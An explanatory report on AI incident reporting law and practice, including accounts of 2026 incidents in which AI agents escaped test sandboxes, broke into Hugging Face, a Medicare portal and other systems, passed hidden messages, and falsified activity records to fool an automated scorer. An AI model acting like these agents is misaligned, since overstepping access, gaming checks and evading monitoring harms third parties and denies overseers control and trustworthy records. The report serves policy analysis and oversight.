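# Incident reporting and hazard disclosure for AI systems

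## What are incident reporting and hazard disclosure, and what are they for?

Incident reporting is the practice of telling a public authority, or another body that can act on the information, that a system has caused or nearly caused harm. Hazard disclosure happens earlier, when the maker of a system tells the public, a regulator or its customers what could go wrong. Airlines, hospitals, drug companies and nuclear plants have worked under both kinds of rules for decades, but the rules for artificial intelligence are new. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task) as of November 2025. Other US states have followed since.

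### From hazard to harm: an invented example

Suppose a company develops an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to do office work on its own. During testing, engineers notice that when something blocks a task, the agent sometimes searches for a password and uses it to get past the block. The flaw hasn't harmed anyone, but it is a hazard, which is a condition of a system that could lead to harm, whether or not it has done so yet.

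A hospital buys the agent and connects it to its medication records. The same network holds a file containing an administrator's password. The hazard now has something to act on. Wei and Heim call this stage a "situation", and it amounts to exposure.

One night the agent encounters a locked record, finds the password, opens the record and overwrites a dose. A pharmacist notices the unusual dose before the drug is dispensed. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. A month later the same thing happens at a second hospital, but nobody notices, and a patient receives four times the intended dose. In the usage Wei and Heim take from safety science, the near miss and the overdose are both incidents because both are events. The agent's habit of searching for passwords is not an incident, because it is a tendency that was present before either event.

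The law could require disclosure at any of these points. It could make the developer describe the password problem in its system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. It could make the developer warn the hospital directly. It could require or invite the first hospital to report its near miss, and the second hospital might then have removed its own password file in time. After the overdose, it could require the developer, the hospital or both to notify an authority within days and send a fuller account later. Earlier reports can prevent more harm, but more of them will concern flaws that would never have hurt anyone.

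### Does a near miss count as an incident?

The main public definitions disagree. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, wrote its definitions so that regulators in different countries could share them. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and certain other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", so the term covers near misses as well as flaws in a system.

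The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection that opened in 2020, define an incident more broadly than the OECD does, as "an alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, where only the surrounding circumstances prevented harm. The paper classes this as an incident, but under the OECD's wording it would be a hazard. A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, also includes events that potentially cause harm, according to a comparison of definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

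By 2022 the database's review queue held a backlog of dangers that had not yet produced any event. McGregor (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed a second tier called "issues" so that editors could keep them. The editors have since said they will harmonise "issues" with the OECD's "hazards". That would align the terms for flaws, but the database and the OECD would still differ on whether near misses count as incidents.

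The disagreement matters more once a definition is written into law, because it then determines who must report what. The EU AI Act's definition mainly covers harm that has already occurred, while California's law also covers one kind of deceptive behaviour by a model before it causes any harm. Under a rule limited to harm, nobody would have to report the night at the first hospital to an authority. A lot of information could be lost this way. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Nobody knows whether the ratio is similar for AI, because there is no widely adopted system for reporting AI near misses, as Sidhu and colleagues point out.

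### What developers know and governments do not

In the invented example, the developer knows about the test result and the first hospital knows about the altered dose, but the government knows about neither. An outsider would take the wrong figure for a typing error, and only the agent's logs could show otherwise. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what an investigator is likely to need: logs of the agent's activity, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools it used. Developers and the organisations that deploy agents hold these records, and a government cannot reconstruct them from outside.

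Regulators cannot count on companies to volunteer information about incidents and hazards. A company that discloses a problem risks bad press, lawsuits and helping its competitors, while much of the benefit goes to other companies' customers. A legal duty to report changes these incentives. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that a reporting system can reveal new sources of risk without regulators having to specify the harms in advance. It also argues that companies bear a reporting cost only when an adverse event occurs. This somewhat understates the cost, since a company must keep logs and pay people to read them in order to notice such events.

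Signs of trouble may be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the businesses that build on a model, so no single firm, including the developer, sees all of them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If only developers had a duty to report, problems seen only by someone else, such as a pharmacist, would be missed.

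### What public incident databases can and cannot show

Where there is no duty to report, the public record comes largely from journalism. Contributors send the AI Incident Database mostly news articles, which human editors sort into incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database's numbering had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026, with 148 entries added in three months. An earlier roundup by Atherton counted 108 in the three months to January. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead uses language models to scan and classify clusters of news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) recorded 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor in spring 2026, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. By September, the monitor listed about 17,048 incidents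 and hazards combined.

The two collections probably draw on much the same news, so a good deal of the sixfold difference in incidents comes from their methods. The OECD monitor processes stories in a four-day window, so later coverage of the same event can be counted as a new one. It also includes articles about trends that don't describe a particular event.

Neither count measures how often AI does harm. Mengesha and colleagues explain that before a case enters a database, someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as its cause, keep a record and pass it on, and the database's editors must then find the report and judge it to be within scope. A shocking chatbot reply to an American user easily meets these conditions, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably does not. Editors' interests also affect which cases are recorded.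 At least fifteen of the 148 entries in the summer roundup concern Kosovo because Atherton had gone back through local coverage there, and the roundup warns against treating such clusters as evidence of how often incidents occur.

California requires companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days, which offers a rare chance to check a news-based record against a compulsory one. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the two for January 2019 to February 2025. The news-based database never showed more than four incidents a month, while the state's files showed as many as 22 collisions. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 would be perfect). When the researchers sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, the two records agreed 15.3% of the time, against 9.7%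 expected by chance. Part of the mismatch may come from scope, because the database also includes some events outside California, but anyone relying on the news would still have misread the pattern of collisions.

Harms that happen in private are even less likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They then combined figures OpenAI had published about its own users with estimates of chatbot traffic, and calculated that there were roughly 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The result is rough because it applies one company's numbers to every chatbot, and it counts bad answers, not injuries. It also suggests that conversations in which users sought support on these subjects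 tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share of bad answers fell while their number rose, which news stories alone could not have shown.

The databases are still useful for showing that a kind of harm exists, establishing a minimum for how often it occurs, and preserving details of individual cases. Abraham and colleagues also argue that specialists who know an industry can learn more from the entries than a statistical model can. From the reports alone, they could trace when robotaxi fleets arrived in California and when they left.

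### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

A government that wants better information than this has to decide what sort of reporting system to build. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries and identified seven dimensions of system design.

| Dimension | Options | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Stop the next overdose, or hold someone responsible for this one? |
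| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Does the pharmacist report, or the developer? To a regulator or another body? |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Is an altered dose a safety matter, or is the use of the password a security matter too? |
| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Does the duty begin with the test result or with the injury? |
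| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | May the first hospital keep quiet? |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Who learns the pharmacist's name? |
| Action after the report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Do other hospitals hear of it? Does an inspector call? |

Proposals for AI often omit several of these dimensions. In the longer version of their paper, from 2025, Wei and Heim reviewed 30 articles and policy reports on AI incident reporting and found only three that discussed all seven. Twenty-one did not discuss anonymity, and eighteen did not discuss whether reporting would be compulsory.

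### Learning and accountability

The choice of goal largely determines the other six. A system built for learning needs as many honest accounts as it can get, including trivial and embarrassing ones, so that others can fix the same weakness. The technician who left the password on the network may be the person best able to explain the altered dose, but will write frankly only if no punishment follows. Such a system therefore works best with voluntary and confidential reports, protection from penalties, and a recipient that cannot impose fines. US aviation, for instance, has a voluntary scheme that sends reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines.

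Accountability requires nearly the opposite. Someone must be able to identify the company, establish what it did, and order a correction or a penalty. Reporting therefore has to be mandatory, since few companies will volunteer information that could get them fined, and the reports have to go to a regulator. Publishing them may also help, because victims and customers can't act on problems they don't know about.

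Using one channel for both makes each less effective. Companies will stop reporting voluntarily if a regulator can use their reports to fine them, but if every report earns immunity, a company can escape a penalty by confessing first. Wei and Heim find that systems with both goals are rare and suggest that a government wanting both may need separate systems. In the example, the overdose would go to a regulator under a legal duty and the near miss to a confidential body.

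The conflict is only partial, because other companies can learn from a compulsory report and pressure can itself make systems safer. Wei and Heim cite research on US data breaches in which mandatory reporting to state attorneys general cut consumers' identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred careless practices. However, separate reporting channels do not stop a lawyer from requesting the confidential file, and fear of that request affects what people write down.

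### The legal terms

The patient could sue for negligence, arguing that the developer or the hospital owed them the care a reasonable company would have taken, and that its failure to take that care injured them. The patient could also sue under product liability law, which holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for injuries from defective products, in some cases no matter how careful they were.

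The patient might allege failure to warn, meaning that the product was defective, or its maker negligent, because users were not told about a danger. Here, the developer had seen the agent use stray passwords in testing and had not told the hospital.

Much would depend on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable company would have expected this kind of harm. The engineers' test notes would help the patient show that the company should have expected it. The patient's lawyers could get those notes through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. They could also ask for the first hospital's near-miss report, unless some rule protected it. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if the reports were safe from discovery, though this figure reflects stated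 intentions rather than behavior.

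## What happened in the AI incidents of 2026, and how did they come to light?

By May 2026, real agents inside OpenAI were behaving much like the invented hospital agent in the previous section. When they could not finish a task in the permitted way, some of them looked for another way, and a few got into other organisations' computers. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since reported break-ins by their own models. In most of these cases, outsiders learned what had happened weeks or months later, usually because the developer decided to tell them.

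### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's public platform, where developers share AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to see the models' full ability, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. It had also confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the open internet. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and came to suspect that Hugging Face held useful information about the test.

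According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other services. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already for sale.

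Hugging Face staff were the first to detect the intrusion, with the help of AI tools, in the week of 13 July, and they shut it down. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack. The company said it had found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, had informed law enforcement, and did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

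On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by its agents, which had gone on to attack the company's own infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. The company learned from OpenAI that day that OpenAI's agents were probably involved, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

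### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May. On 12 May, agents that were meant to work in isolation began leaving one another messages on an internal server. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with internet use that broke the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

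On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the server. Responders took it offline the next day after discovering that agents had gained administrator control of it. On 6 July OpenAI reported the underlying flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the server software. The tests resumed on 7 July, and four days later agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

For everyone outside OpenAI, these events were near misses. OpenAI accepts in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages. Yet another team at the company had seen such messages in May. That information had not reached the people who needed it, so at least part of the failure was in the company's internal reporting.

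OpenAI (2026) mentioned none of these signs in its first public statement, which described the breach as an "unprecedented cyber incident" and called the findings preliminary. OpenAI staff first described the agents' messages on 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference covered in Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). The technical report, published on 26 August, gave the full chronology, including the decision to let the June run continue.

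### What the outside investigators could examine

On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment for the work, but OpenAI provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

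Their agreement with OpenAI listed seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the design of the test had contributed, a question OpenAI asked them to add

To help answer these questions, OpenAI gave them a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. They also interviewed nine researchers.

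The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. The investigators also corrected OpenAI's first account of the motive. OpenAI had said in July that the models were after the test's solutions, but the transcripts suggested that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Some agents had also falsified small parts of their own activity records. Where their reasoning included a motive, it was to deceive the automated scorer and not a human.

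Under the agreement, the investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, or how well OpenAI had investigated and repaired the damage. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Almost all the data came from 7 July or later.

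OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version. The investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report had contained more than a hundred. In an unusually frank footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a difficult experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

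Nobody could read that much material in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught errors in its work, expected they had missed others, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but it covers little of what the company did. Shortly after the breach, Arnold and Llerena (2026) asked in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* how long detection took, whether there had been similar incidents before, and how quickly OpenAI told those affected. OpenAI's technical report answers these questions at least in part. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings, but Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication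 and had no mandate to check it. Neither OpenAI's report nor the investigators' report fully explains why the May observations did not reach the right people. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but that their report did not really discuss "OpenAI's organizational failures".

### The Medicare portal

About three weeks before the Hugging Face breach, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services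 Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

The chronology of the breach is unusually exact because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November, at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had found.

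Nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and word reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials nine days after the email was sent. The government caused some of this delay, but reporting the break-in to a public tip line probably added to it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. Hollingworth (2026) reported the speech on 24 September in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, and added that three other government systems might have been compromised.

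### Anthropic and other developers

Between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, but still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Testers working for the UK government reported a separate case.

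Other events involving Anthropic's models were less like hacking, including a false tip to Philadelphia police and 20 visa applications on a live government site. A log search for break-ins could easily miss events like these, since anyone can use a police tip line or a visa form.

In July, only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had publicly disclosed containment failures, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted. KQED warned that the other companies' silence was not evidence that they had had no failures. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

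At least one case came to light through the press rather than a developer's announcement. Mission Local describes a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

### OpenAI's running list

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These were the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early October that the company would disclose more incidents, but that none was as severe as those already public (Constantin, 6 October 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*).

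Four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data, had come to light by 16 October. OpenAI rated two of them "critical", and had neither discovered nor disclosed them until months after they occurred. That brought the list to 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI was working back through old records and may not yet have reached later events, so the clustering doesn't necessarily mean that agents behaved better after June.

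### How long each step took

The Hugging Face and Medicare cases have the most detailed public timelines. The table below also includes the two earlier episodes inside OpenAI, and it lists the Hugging Face breach twice because the victim and the developer discovered it separately.

| Event | Occurrence to detection | Detection to telling the affected party | Telling them to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
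| Agents' messages inside OpenAI, from 12 May | About 14 days | No outside party identified | 71 days after detection (5 August) |
| Agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal server, 26 June | 9 days, with a first alert after 1 day | 1 day (to the software's maker) | 30 days (5 August) |
| Hugging Face breach from 11 July, as Hugging Face saw it | About 2 to 4 days | Hugging Face was the affected party | About 1 to 3 days after detection (16 July) |
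| The same breach, as OpenAI saw it | 8 days to the alert, 9 to the link with Hugging Face | Same day as the link | 1 day (21 July) |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 14 days (24 September) |

A reporting deadline usually starts when a company discovers an event, as California's 15-day deadline does, so it can shorten the second and third delays but not the first. It would not have made OpenAI tell Hugging Face about its agents any sooner, because OpenAI did so on the day it made the connection. In the Medicare case, a 15-day limit on telling the victim would have brought the email forward by at least two weeks, and a three-day limit by almost four, but neither would have shortened the 54 days before discovery.

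A deadline might have mattered more for the episodes that had not yet hurt anyone outside OpenAI. A 15-day limit starting from the observations of 26 May would have expired on 10 June, a month before agents entered Hugging Face. Starting from the discovery of 5 July, the same limit would have expired on 20 July, after the breach was over, but a three-day limit would have expired on 8 July, three days before the breach. This assumes that the rule would have covered such events and that the recipient would have recognised the danger and warned the right people. The second assumption is a large one, because OpenAI had far more information and still restarted the tests.

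Detection depends on someone checking the logs in time. Hugging Face found the intruding agents within days. OpenAI, which was running them, took about a week longer to connect them to the breach. It found the Medicare case only by going back through what it described as billions of past runs. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not make companies detect incidents sooner, and a company that never searches its records faces fewer deadlines.

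Some of the time before publication is useful. Services Australia spent part of those two weeks confirming and repairing the flaw, and an earlier announcement could have drawn other attackers to it. The 36 hours in an unread inbox had no such benefit, but a deadline for the developer wouldn't have prevented that delay. The agency needed a contact point that someone was monitoring.

### Who brought the events to light

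The clearest way to sort the cases is by who first told anyone outside the developer.

| Route | Cases |
|---|---|
| Legal duty to report | None known |
| Developer's choice | More than 20: OpenAI's list of 19, which may overlap with other rows, and Anthropic's four |
| Victim | One: Hugging Face |
| Outside tester | One: the case that UK government testers reported |
| Journalists | One: the German website |

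The Medicare breach came to light because OpenAI found it and chose to tell the agency, and the Australian government then made it public. Hugging Face revealed that it had been attacked, but the public did not learn that OpenAI's agents were behind the attack until OpenAI admitted it five days later. In August, a California official told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face breach had not met the state's legal threshold for a report.

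Because so much of the record depends on developers, the number of cases attached to each company is a poor guide to how its models behave. OpenAI's 19 cases reflect that it searched extensively and chose to publish the results. A developer with the same problems that had not searched, or had not published what it found, would have a shorter list.

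## What must AI developers report under US law?

No federal law requires AI developers to report incidents. Three states do require it, and California's law was the first. Federal agencies have published voluntary guidance on handling incidents. The White House has called reporting an obligation but has announced no penalty for companies that don't report.

### California: who has to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can exceed the threshold by adding training to a smaller model.

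The law can apply to models that a developer hasn't released, and a report must state whether the incident involved internal use. The unreleased research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face could therefore fall under the law if it was large enough.

All frontier developers must report incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

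Organisations that only use a model have no duty to report. The hypothetical hospital whose agent altered a dose would not have to tell the state, even after a patient was hurt. The pharmacist could report the incident, because the law lets the public submit reports, but the state only has to review reports from developers. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

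### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which the law limits to four kinds of event:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds.)
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
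3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

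- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Only the fourth kind of incident can occur before anyone is harmed. If criminals stole the weights of the most capable model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft unless it led to someone being hurt. The invented overdose might qualify as the third kind, since a patient was injured. That would depend on whether an agent that uses a password nobody gave it counts as a "loss of control", which the law does not define. The near miss at the first hospital would not qualify.

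According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lawmakers responded to opponents of an earlier, broader version of the bill by limiting some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030.

### Deadlines, contents and confidentiality

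A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents. It does not require a developer to tell anyone about a potentially lethal flaw found before any such incident occurs. If a developer's model attacks an organisation, the reporting section does not require the developer to warn that organisation.

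The report itself can be very short. It has to give:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The developer does not have to send logs, explain the cause or describe repairs. If it learns more, it can choose whether to file an amended report. Arnold and Llerena doubt that reports with so little detail would answer the questions that matter after a breach, such as how hard the agents' restrictions were to escape and what safeguards the developer planned before restarting its tests.

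The Office of Emergency Services must review each developer's report. It or the state attorney general may then pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. The law exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act, so the public cannot obtain them through a records request to the state. The reporting section, in Counsel Stack's copy, contains nothing on whether someone suing the developer could demand the same report.

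From 1 January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. Few companies train models this large, so the summary will probably have to be vague to protect their identities, but it should at least show whether developers have reported anything.

If a large frontier developer fails to report, the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. For a company that only just qualifies as large, each penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

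SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection for reporting a danger depends on the same high threshold. An OpenAI employee who saw the agents' messages in May 2026 would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the messages pointed to a danger on that scale, or that the company had broken the law.

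### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Arnold and Llerena write that these two laws and California's define the term identically. An event outside California's definition should therefore fall outside the other two, unless officials or courts in those states interpret the wording differently.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to any of the incidents of 2026. According to the governor's announcement, developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers.

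The shorter deadline may make less difference than it appears to, because the 72 hours would start only after a company had decided that it had something to report. A company will usually know this quickly when someone has died, but it might spend weeks deciding whether a model deceived its developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena criticise limits on sharing what a state learns from developers' assessments of their internal use of AI. This is their main concern about Illinois, and they use an agency there as their example. The assessments may cover deceptive behaviour that never becomes a reportable incident. If the agency cannot share them, federal officials with more expertise in national security may never see them.

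### Did the Hugging Face breach qualify?

The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it is not one of the first three kinds of incident. To qualify as the fourth, it must meet every part of the definition. Arnold and Llerena assessed it against each part in July, before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on 26 August. The later facts strengthen the case that the breach meets one part, but do not settle it.

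The first part is deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might meet it because the agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information. But the agents may simply have used every means available, and nothing published at the time showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. The investigators later described falsified activity records, which look more like deception, even if the apparent target was the automated scorer.

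The law also requires that the purpose of the deception be to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents left their sandbox by exploiting a software flaw, which defeats a control but doesn't necessarily deceive anyone. Fooling a scorer is deceptive, but a program that grades a test is arguably neither a control nor a monitor. The best argument for reporting would rest on the falsified records, because staff rely on such records to see what agents have done, regardless of why the agents changed them.

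Next, the behaviour must occur outside a test designed to elicit it. The agents were taking a hacking test, but Arnold and Llerena argue that it was not designed to elicit deception or meant to involve an attack on a real company, so this condition is arguably met. Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation", but the text excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour in question. The difference matters because many of the 2026 break-ins happened during tests. A general exclusion for testing would also leave out the four Anthropic cases, regardless of what the models did.

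The hardest requirement to meet is that the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the potential consequences of its actions. In their view, a breach with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the definition.

The agents did two of the things listed in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk: they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. But the law also requires a link to harm on a very large scale, and it gives no baseline for deciding whether the risk has "increased". If the baseline is what OpenAI believed before the breach, the agents' behaviour surely showed more risk, but if it is the risk from other models with similar abilities, the answer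 is much less clear.

State officials took a firmer view than Arnold and Llerena, who concluded only that the breach was "arguably" not reportable. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that it "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the state did not mean SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Mission Local does not report which part of the definition the office thought was missing. The spokesperson's point does not settle this, because a cybersecurity incident can also involve a model deceiving its developer.

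Snow also spoke 16 days before the reports of 26 August. His statement, which is not a court ruling, is good evidence of how the state applies the law but weaker evidence of how it would treat the falsified records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, has announced an investigation into the hack.

A mandatory report would have added little for this breach. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after the company had told the public. The duty to report matters more when a developer has not announced an event. The developer alone then decides whether the event meets a complicated definition, often before investigating it. Arnold and Llerena object that a report should help officials find out whether a model was deceptive or dangerous, whereas under the current laws the developer needs to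 know that before reporting.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether developers have had nothing to report, reported privately or ignored the duty.

### Attempts to strengthen California's law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it supported only after the governor signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define serious incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections during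 model development.

This wording would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, where an agent retrieved non-public data. It probably would not cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own server, because no third party's information was at stake. This gap is serious because the takeover came to light days before the Hugging Face breach. The wording also would not cover the false tip to Philadelphia police that Anthropic disclosed, because anyone can submit a tip without bypassing a security control.

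Nathan Calvin of Encode AI welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. A Business Insider journalist was more suspicious, observing that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

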